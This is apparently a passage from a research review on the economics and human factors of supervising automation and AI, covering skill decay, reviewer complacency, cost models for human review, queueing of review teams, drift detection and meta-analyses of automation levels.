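This effect is limited because an operator can't miss more than 100% of failures. If she misses 20% of them today, her miss rate can rise at most fivefold. So if the automation fails less than a fifth as often as before, the expected loss from unrecovered failures must fall, even if she misses every failure. The risk of a higher loss is greatest when reliability improves only modestly and people currently recover well. If the operator misses only 1% of failures today, even a fiftyfold improvement in reliability does not guarantee a lower loss.

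One reason recovery might get worse is lack of experience. Wickens points out that a failure which happens 0.1% of the time across all users may never have happened to a typical individual, so her first one is a black swan failure. Another reason is that employers may cut back on practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that can have its workers do some of the work themselves, which reduces current output but preserves the skill they will need if an AI system fails. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm has less reason to do this, so it gives workers less practice.

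Yet the workers may need more practice at just that point. *The Institutional Window* (2026) discusses a result from Singh and colleagues that it calls the reliability paradox. If people learn only from the AI's failures, the share of cases they must handle themselves to keep their skill constant is

rate of forgetting / (rate of learning × AI failure rate + rate of forgetting).

If the rates of learning and forgetting are equal, this comes to 91% of cases when the AI fails one time in ten and 99% when it fails one time in 100. Taken literally, the result would leave almost nothing to automate. But people can also learn from simulators, drills and ordinary practice, so the result is better evidence that dealing with failures won't keep people skilled on its own, and a weaker guide to how much work they should keep doing by hand.

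As with the reactor, an analyst can't simply multiply the miss rates of a person and a machine. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) does this for a person who catches 80% of hazards and an AI that catches 60%, and calculates that 8% of hazards get past both. The paper notes that complacency could reduce the benefit. If the person catches only half of the 40% that the AI misses, 20% get past both, the same share she would miss alone.

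### Whether the gain survives

None of this means that better automation usually makes things worse overall. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation in which people and an automated checker look for errors in the same work. The checker is unavailable a fifth of the time. The organisation knows that skills fade without practice, and it chooses how much practice and training to pay for to minimise the total cost of upkeep and undetected errors. The results below come from a simulation with invented values.

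| | Least informative checker | Most informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails after a long working spell | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors missed during interruptions, on average | 23.0% | 41.3% |
| Errors missed over the whole period | 15.0% | 8.8% |

With the better checker, the organisation stops routine practice altogether, and its staff do very badly when the checker first fails. The organisation still misses fewer errors overall and has lower total costs. In this case, the staff's loss of skill offsets only part of the gain from better automation.

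That result assumes that the organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from its errors. In the same model, with a checker of intermediate quality, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps much less skill in reserve. It detects 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all the harm. The cost of an unrecovered failure in the net-value formula should therefore include the harm to everyone affected. If a company counts only its own losses, the calculated level of automation will be too high from society's point of view.

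An organisation may also want a minimum standard of recovery, whatever the expected value. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of always keeping enough skill to detect at least half of all errors while the checker is down. With the two less informative checkers, this costs nothing extra because the organisation would keep that much skill anyway. With the most informative one, it adds about 15% to total costs. A designer choosing a degree of automation can apply the same idea by first ruling out designs in which recovery is too likely to fail, then picking the one with the highest net value from the rest. To check the limit, the designer needs a realistic estimate of how people will respond to an unexpected failure, but does not need to know exactly how rare failures are, which is often the least certain number in the calculation.

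## How can the cost of human oversight be included?

The net-value formula treats the recovery failure probability as fixed for each design, but an organisation can lower it somewhat by paying people to check the automation's work before it takes effect. More checking stops more failures but costs more, so the best degree of automation depends on the cost of review as well as the failure rate.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, put this trade-off into a model. They write the expected loss per decision as

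probability of failure × probability of harm given a failure × expected severity of the harm.

The middle term depends on the automation level, which they call A and measure from 0 to 1. They assume that a faulty output does harm if and only if the system carries it out, so the middle term is the probability that nothing stops the faulty output. If a person is the only safeguard, this is the recovery failure probability. Adding an automatic cut-off would also lower the middle term.

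Srivastava and Sah set the degree of automation, A, to the highest of three scores: how much authority the system has to decide, how hard it is for people to override, and how slowly they would detect a failure. A system that is easy to override therefore still counts as highly automated if nobody would notice its failures. This scoring is a convention rather than a measurement, and combining the scores differently would give a different A.

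### The cheapest level of automation

The total cost per decision is the sum of the cost of running the system, the cost of human oversight and the expected loss. The first two fall as A rises, while the expected loss grows. At the cheapest level, unless it is one of the extremes, a small increase in A saves exactly as much as it adds in expected loss:

probability of failure × expected severity × rise in the probability of harm per unit of A = fall in running and oversight costs per unit of A.

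This point is sure to have the lowest cost if each equal increase in A saves no more than the one before it and adds at least as much to the probability of harm.

Suppose the probability of failure times the expected severity is 1,500 dollars, the probability of harm is A², and running and oversight costs fall linearly from 600 dollars at A = 0 to nothing at A = 1. The condition is then 1,500 × 2A = 600, so the cheapest level is 0.2. It would be 0.4 if harm were half as severe, and 0.1 if failures were twice as common or if running and oversight costs started at 300 dollars. Srivastava and Sah show more generally that the cheapest level is lower when failures are more frequent or more severe, when the probability of harm rises more steeply with A, and when oversight is cheaper.

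*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simpler model, in which an organisation chooses what share of an AI agent's actions to leave unreviewed. If every unreviewed action does the same expected harm, the organisation should review everything when that harm exceeds the price of a review, and nothing when it doesn't. Partial review can be best if errors spread through other unreviewed actions. For example, suppose the expected harm per unreviewed action rises from 30% of the price of a review when almost everything is reviewed to 75% when nothing is. The cheapest policy is then to review about 22% of actions, although reviewing none would cost only about 3% more.

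### A lending example

Srivastava and Sah illustrate their loss formula with a lender that uses AI to decide 1,000 credit applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and each failure that gets through costs $50,000 on average in fines, legal expenses and damage to the lender's reputation. They compare a pipeline with almost no human involvement (A = 0.9) with one in which people review the larger approvals (A = 0.1).

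| Per month | Almost no review | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 30 | 30 |
| Share that gets through | 85% | 15% |
| Failures that do harm | 25.5 | 4.5 |
| Expected loss | $1,275,000 | $225,000 |
| Cost of review | 0 | $100,000 |
| Total | $1,275,000 | $325,000 |

Human review saves the lender 950,000 dollars a month after subtracting its cost. It costs 100 dollars per application and stops an extra 70% of failures. By the earlier break-even reasoning, it pays as long as more than about one application in 350 fails. The AI would have to become roughly ten times as reliable before the lender should drop human review.

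The expected loss is proportional to both the failure rate and the share of failures that get through, so halving either one saves the same amount. The lender should therefore spend its next dollar on whichever it can cut by the larger proportion. Srivastava and Sah believe that organisations spend too much on accurate models and too little on oversight. The example can't show whether they are right, because it includes the cost of review but not the cost of a better model.

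The 15% also looks optimistic, because it implies that people stop 85% of all failures even though they review only approvals above 10,000 dollars.

### How far to trust the model

The model uses the same failure probability at every automation level. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that this may be wrong. A company might test a highly automated system more thoroughly, or the system might handle so many decisions that it encounters more unusual cases. In the lending example, the conclusion holds even if this assumption is fairly far off, but only because the assumed harm is so large compared with the price of review. If the reviewed pipeline fails on 3% of applications, the automatic one would have to fail on less than about 0.76% to be cheaper.

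All the numbers in the example are illustrative, and Srivastava and Sah leave validation to later work. They estimate that a good study would need more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from lightly automated systems. It would also need the number of deployments those incidents came from, because a rate cannot be calculated from a list of accidents alone, and records of failures that people caught in time. Aviation has a well-established confidential system for reporting such failures, but Srivastava and Sah note that medical AI and content moderation have nothing as standardised.

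### What one large loss can tell an analyst

Srivastava and Sah also apply their formula to a real accident. On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost a fortune in 45 minutes because of a software error. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order settling its case against the firm. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and old code on that server began sending orders without stopping. It produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

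Srivastava and Sah put the loss at 440 million dollars and the most the firm could have lost at about 500 million. They take 0.9 as the probability of harm given a failure, and write

440 million ≈ probability of failure × 0.9 × 500 million.

This gives a failure probability of about 98% per deployment, which they describe as near-certain.

The conclusion does not follow, because the left side of the formula should be an expected loss, and 440 million dollars is what the firm lost in one deployment that failed. An expected loss is an average over all the deployments the firm might make, including the many in which nothing goes wrong. A loss of that size could occur even if only one deployment in 1,000 failed, so it is almost no evidence of how often such failures happen. To estimate that, an analyst would have to count the firm's deployments and how many of them failed.

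The calculation also gives an impossible result when its inputs change slightly. With the SEC's figure for the loss, more than 460 million dollars, the failure probability exceeds 100%. The formula requires the average severity, but the 500 million dollars is a maximum. The 0.9 is the automation level, used as if it were a probability, although the same level corresponds to a probability of 0.85 in the lending example.

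The error matters when Srivastava and Sah use the 98% to value better oversight. They suppose that an automatic halt and human approval of unusual orders would reduce the probability of harm from 0.9 to 0.15, cutting the expected loss by 83% whatever the failure probability. The saving in dollars, however, depends on that probability. At 98%, it is about 370 million dollars per deployment, and almost any control would be worth buying. At one in 1,000, it is 375,000 dollars. They put the cost of oversight at 1 to 5 million dollars a year, so oversight would then pay for itself only if the firm made at least 3 to 14 such deployments a year.

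The accident does show that severity can depend on how people respond. Before the market opened, the firm's system sent 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up but could not quickly tell where it came from. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers fail as well. If the losses had mounted evenly, stopping the system after five minutes would have limited them to about 50 million dollars. The model treats harm as all-or-nothing, so it cannot easily represent a slow recovery that still prevents most of the loss. An analyst could allow for this by letting the expected severity depend on the automation level too.

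### Reviewers who check less when errors are rare

The lending example also assumes that reviewers stop 85% of failures however rare failures are. Complacency makes that unlikely. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a study in which people detected more automation failures when the automation was less reliable. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) similarly reports that people labelling data missed more targets when targets were rarer. In one condition where 10% of the items were targets, they missed over half of them.

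Checking less can also be a sensible response to better automation. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who decides how long to check a draft written by AI. If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. Each further minute of checking finds fewer errors than the last, so at some point it is no longer worth the time. Lijo shows that the worker should stop when the share of drafts with an undetected error has fallen to

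κ / (cost of an error that gets through − cost of repairing one that is found).

In his example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average and repairing it takes 10, while an error that gets through creates 600 minutes of later work. The worker should not check at all if the AI's error rate is below 5/590, or about 0.85%. His formula gives the following results for several error rates:

| Drafts with an error | Minutes of checking | Errors caught | Drafts that go out with an error |
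|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |

As the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the work gets faster but no more accurate, because the worker uses the whole improvement to save time. If the worker caught a fixed 85% of errors, only 0.15% of drafts would go out with an error when the AI makes errors in 1% of them, which is less than a fifth of the figure in the table. Lijo finds that accuracy does not stay exactly constant with other detection curves.

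The worker also has to know the AI's error rate. In the same example, a worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per draft when the true rate is high enough, but the extra errors turn this into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A worker who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses only 7 minutes. To be confident enough to stop checking, the organisation would need to check about 350 drafts in a row without finding an error.

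Lijo tested part of this with AI reviewers, which checked figures in short briefs against company filings. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The reviewer tended to check either everything or almost nothing, whereas the model predicts a gradual change. The experiment does not show how people would behave.

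Workers and employers may also disagree about how much checking is worthwhile. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who weigh the effort of checking against their own stake in the result, which is usually smaller than their employer's. In this model, a more capable AI can then leave the employer worse off, because workers who are poor at checking start delegating tasks they used to do better by hand.

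Huang and colleagues show how to estimate the catch rate from real data, using one clinician's readings of chest X-rays. The clinician working alone was completely right on 44.7% of 38 cases. With the AI's help, the clinician was completely right on 39.5% and took about a third less time. The AI by itself was right on 36.8%. In their model, these results imply that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors, compared with 85% in the lending example. The estimate is very rough because the results for the AI alone and the clinician with the AI differ by a single case.

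Paying for more review may not help if people check the wrong things. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people supervised AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the results but did not gather the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they were about equally confident whether or not they had found it. The amount of review an AI needs also depends on more than its accuracy. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability target of 76%.

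### When reviewers are scarce and the automation drifts

So far, each review has had a fixed cost. But when a team of specialists does the reviews, each task sent to them also delays the tasks behind it. The automation may also become less reliable over time, for example when fraudsters change their methods. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) combines both problems in one model.

Tasks arrive at random, and the AI gives each a risk score between 0 and 1. A controller then either lets the AI handle the task or sends it to a team of reviewers. If the AI handles it, the cost is the expected harm from an error, which rises with the score. Sending it to the reviewers costs a fixed fee. Delay adds a cost that grows with the number of tasks awaiting or under review. The controller tries to minimise the total cost over time, giving less weight to future costs.

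When the AI has drifted, a task with a given risk score is more likely to go wrong than before, but the score does not reflect this. In the model, the controller always knows whether the AI has drifted, which makes the problem easier than it is in reality.

The best policy is to send a task to a reviewer when

expected cost of an AI error ≥ review fee + cost of making the queue one task longer.

The last term covers all the future delay the extra task causes. It is small when the team is idle and grows with the backlog, so a busy team should review only the riskier tasks.

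In Wang and Rachev's simulation of content moderation, ten tasks arrive per minute, and reviewing one costs 2 units. An AI error costs 50 × score² on average when the AI is stable and twice as much when it has drifted, which is a fifth of the time. Five reviewers each handle 1.2 tasks a minute, or 6 in total (the paper gives 7.5, which seems to be a slip). The following table applies the rule to these inputs, with an invented queue cost of 3 units in the second row.

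| Cost of a longer queue | Review scores above (stable) | Tasks sent per minute | Review scores above (drifted) | Tasks sent per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 6.6 | 0.14 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 3.9 | 0.22 | 6.0 |

In the first row, the controller accounts only for the review fee and sends the team more work than it can do, even when the AI is stable, so the backlog grows without limit. Including the cost of delay reduces the team's workload, but does so by letting the AI handle riskier tasks.

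Drift raises the cost of each error, which pushes the threshold down so that more tasks are reviewed. It also makes space in the queue more valuable, because a rush of reviews is expected, and this pushes the threshold up. Wang and Rachev prove that drift lowers the threshold if the first effect is always at least as large as the second. They report that the threshold also falls in their simulation, although the simulation may not meet this condition, because drift hardly changes the cost of tasks with scores near zero.

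A limited team may also be unable to meet a safety standard. Suppose a company required review of every task above the thresholds in the first row. Averaged over stable and drifted periods, this would send about 6.8 tasks a minute to a team that can handle 6. Wang and Rachev show that no policy can then both meet the standard and keep the queue finite, so the company must hire more reviewers or accept fewer tasks. A sixth reviewer would raise capacity to 7.2 tasks a minute, which would be enough in the long run, but a backlog would still build up whenever the AI drifted.

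The simulation compares three policies.

| | One fixed threshold | Adjusts to the queue only | Adjusts to the queue and drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total cost | 58.37 | 27.00 | 26.05 |
| Average queue length | 0.22 | 5.78 | 6.14 |
| Severe error rate | 40.85% | 4.65% | 2.54% |

Wang and Rachev emphasise that the best policy costs 55% less than the fixed threshold, but this is poor evidence against fixed thresholds. The queue under the fixed threshold was very short, which suggests that it sent the reviewers almost nothing and was a weak policy to compare against. With the stated inputs and a capacity of 6 tasks a minute, standard queueing formulas give a cost of about 22 units per minute for a fixed threshold of 0.28. If the published costs are also per minute, this is lower than the cost of the supposedly optimal policy, so the published results and inputs seem inconsistent. Knowing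 about drift reduces total cost by only 3.5%, although it nearly halves the rate of severe errors. A controller who has to discover the drift first would gain less, and experiments are needed to find out whether people notice declining reliability.

Wang and Rachev also assume that reviewers never make mistakes, which they acknowledge as a limitation. If reviewers corrected only 70% of the AI's errors, a review would be worth less, so the threshold with a stable AI and an idle team would rise from 0.20 to about 0.24.

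Reviewers may also become less accurate as they tire. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a system that considers how many cases a person has already done when deciding which to give her. They assume that her accuracy improves briefly as she warms up and then declines. In one example, it starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. Their system was more accurate than earlier methods that treat human accuracy as constant, but the tired experts were simulated, so the result depends on how realistic the assumed decline is.

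A crowded queue can also make each review shorter. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model reviewers who judge how risky each AI draft looks and decide how long to spend on it. Errors they miss come back later as extra work for the same team. In one of their calculations, a larger share of the drafts becomes risky, which lengthens the queue and makes the reviewers' time more valuable. The reviewers then pass a draft unchecked if its chance of containing an error is below 33%, up from 11%. A catch rate measured in a quiet period would therefore overstate the catch rate in periods when the AI makes the most errors.

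## Can experiments supply the numbers the calculation needs?

The net-value formula needs three inputs that depend on people: the routine gain, the workload relief and the recovery failure probability. Experiments show fairly well whether each rises or falls as automation increases. They also measure the size of some of these changes, but the sizes vary so much from task to task that an analyst can rarely apply them to a different design.

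The main attempt to pool the evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Wickens and three colleagues. They gathered 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, starting from manual control. They then ranked the same conditions by an outcome, such as how well people performed, and treated two conditions as tied if the difference was not statistically significant. They then measured how closely the two rankings agreed.

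Their measure was Kendall's tau. To calculate it, take every possible pair of conditions and check whether the one with more automation also has the higher outcome. If there are no ties, tau is

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Tau is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if there is no overall tendency either way. A tau of .5 means that three-quarters of the pairs are in the same order. The averages across experiments were as follows.

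| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .51 |
| Performance after a return to manual control | 9 | −.34 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 |

The directions of the results fit the lumberjack effect. The result for routine performance is the most secure, since only one of the 16 experiments showed the opposite trend. In five of the nine experiments on manual control, people did worse after more automation.

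The evidence that more automation reduces workload is weaker than it looks. Workload fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four. Wickens and his colleagues calculated a 5.6% chance of an average this low if automation had no effect. But their test statistic, −1.284 with 12 experiments, implies about 11%, so they seem to have halved the probability one extra time.

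### Why these figures cannot go into a cost formula

Tau measures the order of the conditions but not how far apart they are. Suppose that more automation raises the recovery failure probability from 10% to 11% in one experiment and from 10% to 40% in another. If both differences are significant, both experiments have the same tau. With the gain and accident cost from the earlier 10,000-dollar example, however, the break-even failure probability is 1 in 34 for the first experiment and 1 in 1,001 for the second.

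The taus of .51 and −.34 measure only how consistently performance improves or worsens. An occasional large loss can far outweigh a consistent small gain, so automation isn't necessarily worthwhile just because .51 is further from zero. Sample size also affects tau, because a real difference may count as a tie in a small experiment. Wickens and his colleagues knew that ranks were crude, but they used them because few of the original experiments reported effect sizes, and leaving out the rest would have removed much of the evidence.

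Two of the outcomes also fit the formula badly. The figure for manual control comes from complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the whole task by hand. It is therefore poor evidence about automation that keeps running but gives wrong advice, because the operator first has to notice the error. The figure for situation awareness already partly covers such cases. Some experiments did not test awareness directly, so Wickens and his colleagues counted errors such as following bad advice as signs of poor awareness. Entering the awareness figure separately could therefore count some errors twice.

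### Does the trouble start when automation chooses the action?

The meta-analysis gives a tau of −.90 for manual performance in the experiments that compared automation that only supplies information with automation that also recommends or takes action. Wickens and his colleagues concluded that people are much more vulnerable to failures when automation does more than supply information. They advise designers who worry about a return to manual control to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

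Six experiments crossed the boundary, but only two of them appear to have a result for manual performance. Their taus are −.816 and −1, and the average, −.91, matches the published figure apart from rounding. The same three researchers in Berlin ran both experiments. The other seven experiments on manual control have an average tau of −.17, which is too weak to distinguish from no effect with so few experiments. The two Berlin experiments therefore also account for much of the overall result.

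One of them also suggests that the boundary is in the wrong place. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, asked 56 engineering students to look after a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a part failed, the student had to identify the fault, order the right repair, and control the affected system by hand for the minute the repair took. A quarter of the students worked without help throughout. The rest had one of three aids in the middle three of five 40-minute blocks. The first aid only diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the actions to take, and the third carried them out once the student agreed.

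| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and advice | Diagnosis, advice and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a fault | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Time oxygen was out of range | 142.5 s | 137.6 s | 103.1 s |
| Students who followed a wrong diagnosis | 43% | 50% | 36% |

Students using any of the aids diagnosed nearly 100% of faults correctly, compared with 91% for those without one. Students using the most automated aid had the best routine performance and reported the largest fall in workload.

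In the last block, everyone worked by hand again. Students who had used either of the two less automated aids kept the oxygen in range better than in the first block, presumably because they had practised. Those whose aid had carried out the actions did slightly worse than before. Going by the published test statistic, this difference explains about 10% of the variation that remains after other effects are removed, and Manzey and colleagues call the evidence weak. The students had not become worse at diagnosing faults.

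The supposed boundary lies between the aid that only diagnosed and the aid that also gave advice, but crossing it did no measurable harm to manual performance. The harm appeared only when the aid carried out the actions as well. The meta-analysis could not show this, because it reduced the three groups to a single tau. One pair of groups was tied and the other two were in the opposite order, which after a correction for the tie gives

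−2 / √(3 × 2) = −.816.

The result would have been the same if the students with the most automated aid had done disastrously.

### The nearest thing to a recovery failure probability

The last row of the table is closer to what the formula needs. At the end of the fourth block, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time. In each group with an aid, between 36% and 50% of the students followed it, while only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. The degree of automation made no clear difference, but with 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed one.

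Even on nearly the same task, the percentage varies a lot. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier experiments by Bahner and others in which 21% and 75% of people followed a wrong diagnosis. Suppose an aid gains 8 dollars per task over hand control, and an unrecovered failure costs 10,000 dollars. If people fail to recover from 21% of the aid's failures, the aid breaks even when it fails about once in 260 tasks, compared with about once in 940 if they fail to recover from 75%.

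A student who followed a wrong diagnosis in this simulation could still recover, because the alarm stayed on after a wrong repair and the student could keep the system stable by hand and try again. As estimates of the chance of failing to recover, these percentages are therefore too high for a system that gives people a second chance, but they may be about right for one where the first wrong action does the harm.

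An analyst also cannot estimate the recovery failure probability by recording whether people check. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than usual, while the students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues think that some of them looked at the readings without taking them in, and ran a second experiment with 88 students to investigate this. It also showed that a failure of the aid affects people more strongly than a run of successes.

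It is also uncertain how far results from students apply to experienced operators. Only three of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used experts in realistic simulations. Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the trade-off in realistic process-control work and did not find it. Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, because the automation was unsuitable and the experiment had no measure of routine performance and may have been too small to detect a difference. Those are good reasons not to treat the result as a refutation, but they don't show that the effect occurs in such work. Skraaning and Jamieson have since studied several airline accidents and begun to classify the ways automation fails, which they consider more complex than experiments usually allow for.

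### At what reliability does an aid stop helping?

Designers sometimes use a simpler rule that an aid for detecting hazards helps if it is right more than about 70% of the time. The figure comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, who collected 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, of people working with and without an imperfect aid. They gave each comparison a positive score if the aid significantly improved performance, a negative one if it significantly harmed it, and zero otherwise. They then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aid's reliability, the share of cases it classified correctly. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

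Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether its software for predicting conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more controllers. They used the size of each effect instead of a score for significance. With 34 comparisons from 12 studies, their line was

effect of the aid = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,

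where the effect is the change in performance in standard deviations. It crosses zero at 65%, which looks like good agreement with Wickens and Dixon, but nine of the 12 studies had also been in the earlier review. The confidence interval is much wider, from 39% to 72%.

Only two of the 12 studies found any harm from an aid, and both came from one research group using similar tasks. Without those two, the line would not cross zero within the data. Reliability explains only about a quarter of the variation between comparisons. Among aids that were right 60% of the time, the effect ranged from a loss of 2.37 standard deviations to a gain of 0.37. Rein and colleagues also warn that only one of the studies was about air traffic control and that most participants were not experts. Experienced controllers already perform well without help, so even an aid that is right 80% or 90% of the time might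 worsen their performance.

More studies would narrow the interval, but no single threshold can be right for every task, because reliability gives misses and false alarms equal weight. Suppose that 50 of 100 cases are hazards, and that a person working alone misses 10 of them and raises 10 false alarms, so she is right 80% of the time. Two aids are each right 70% of the time, but all 30 of one aid's errors are misses, and all 30 of the other's are false alarms. If she always follows the aid, the total costs are as shown below.

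| Cost of a miss / a false alarm | Person alone | Aid that only misses | Aid that only raises false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 / 1 | 110 | 300 | 30 |
| 1 / 10 | 110 | 30 | 300 |

When misses and false alarms cause equal losses, the operator does better alone. When a miss causes ten times the loss of a false alarm, one aid that is less reliable than the operator cuts total losses by almost three-quarters, while another aid with the same reliability as the first nearly triples them.

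The same problem occurs with real aids. The basic on-off alerts in Wickens and Colcombe's two experiments were both right 75% of the time, so by the 70% rule they were equally good. Yet the student pilots judged conflicts more accurately with the one that missed fewer conflicts and gave more false alarms.

Reliability also depends on which cases the analyst counts. Rein and colleagues used results from engineering tests of the conflict software on modified traffic recordings from the Washington area. At its best, the software was right about 96% of the time. That figure includes every pair of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other, and controllers would not have worried about many of these. If the software gets no credit for staying silent when there is no conflict, its reliability falls to 19%. The same software is therefore far above or far below the threshold,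 depending on whether the analyst counts correct silence. The analyst can avoid this problem by entering misses and false alarms separately, with their own costs, as in the reactor example.

Both reviews also left out studies in which people did not know the aid could be wrong, so the 70% figure does not apply to black swan failures.

### Workload relief in partly automated cars

Studies of cars provide much more evidence on workload than the 2014 meta-analysis had. In a partly automated car, the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combines 41 studies of such systems with 1,482 participants. Unlike the earlier meta-analysis, it measures the size of each difference, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small,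 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

They found almost no difference in workload between partly automated and manual driving. The average reduction with automation was 0.04 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.15, which is narrow enough to rule out a substantial average benefit, at least for the kinds of driving in these studies. Supervising the system seems to take about as much effort as driving manually.

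One exception to the average is that drivers rated their workload 0.58 standard deviations lower with automation when they had a second task to do in both modes. Without a second task, the difference was only 0.06. This fits the earlier evidence that automation helps most when people are busy. An analyst should therefore estimate a system's relief for the workload its users will have, rather than enter a fixed amount.

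Automation changed where drivers looked more than it changed their workload. They looked less at the road and mirrors and more at other things, by about half a standard deviation overall. They also did more unrelated tasks such as texting, though the increase was large in simulators but too small to be sure of on real roads. Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers with too little to do look for other ways to occupy themselves. If so, automation gives these drivers little relief but may still leave them less ready to take over.

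The analyst must convert even these effects twice before using them in the formula, first into ordinary units and then into a change in the failure rate. If drivers look away 20% of the time when driving by hand, and the standard deviation between drivers is 10 percentage points, an effect of half a standard deviation means that they look away 25% of the time with automation. The second conversion requires knowing how much more often drivers fail to take over when they look away 25% of the time instead of 20%, which the meta-analysis did not measure.

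### How quickly people notice that automation has got worse

Wang and Rachev's model of a review team assumed that the controller always knows when an AI has become less reliable. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, provide some evidence on how realistic this is. They reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. The aid was initially right either 75% or 90% of the time. Its reliability then stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Participants checked its answers over 100 trials and pressed a button if they thought it had got worse.

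Tan and colleagues fitted a curve to the results to estimate the chance of a report for any loss of reliability. Their estimates imply the following chances that a typical participant would press the button within the 100 trials.

| Fall in reliability | Aid first right 75% of the time | Aid first right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

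Tan and colleagues emphasise how far an aid's reliability must fall before half of people would report it. After 100 trials, this was 2.5 points for the less reliable aid and 4.6 for the more reliable one. They infer that high initial reliability makes people slower to accept that an aid has got worse. This is true in a sense, but the top row of the table shows that people were also much more likely to report a fall in the less reliable aid when nothing had changed. In signal detection terms, they had a lower threshold for reporting a fall. Their sensitivity to a 5-point fall was better with the more reliable aid, with a d′ of about 1.5 compared with 1.0. One likely reason is that a fall from 90% to 85% increases the number of errors by half, while a fall from 75% to 70% increases it by only a fifth.

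People were slow to notice small drops in the aid's reliability. Only about 14% would have reported a 10-point drop within 20 trials, and it took about 40 trials before half would have reported it. For a 5-point drop, reaching half took about 70 trials with the less reliable aid and 90 with the more reliable one. In each case, the aid had made roughly four more errors by that point than it would have made at its original reliability.

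This suggests that unnoticed drift costs roughly four times as much as a single error. If each extra error costs 50 dollars, a typical operator would have an even chance of noticing the decline by the time it had cost about 200 dollars. Drift would probably cost at least this much in practice, because the participants knew that the aid might get worse, and it did in eight of the 12 scenarios each of them completed. They also checked every answer and could see whether it was right. An operator who checks one answer in ten would see only a tenth of the errors, so the aid might make about 40 extra errors before she had as much evidence as the participants did, even if she were just as ready to suspect it.

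## What do Sebok and Wickens's models calculate?

An analyst who can't take a recovery figure from someone else's experiment can try to simulate the operator. *Implementing Lumberjacks and Black Swans Into Model-Based Tools to Support Human–Automation Interaction* (Sebok and Wickens, 2017) describes three NASA-funded software tools for this. ADAT scores designs for an airliner's flight management system. MIDAS-FAST simulates an astronaut operating the space station's robotic arm, and S-PRINT simulates an astronaut looking after the arm and a life-support system at the same time. The tools predict how well people will cope when automation fails, but they don't calculate whether the automation is worth having.

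An operator can't correct a failure she hasn't noticed, so all three tools include N-SEEV, a model of whether and when a person notices a visual event. The letters stand for noticing, salience, effort, expectancy and value.

### Where people look

N-SEEV builds on an older model, SEEV, which predicts where people look while nothing unusual is happening. SEEV divides the workspace into areas, such as a display or a window, and gives each one a score:

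salience − effort + expectancy + value.

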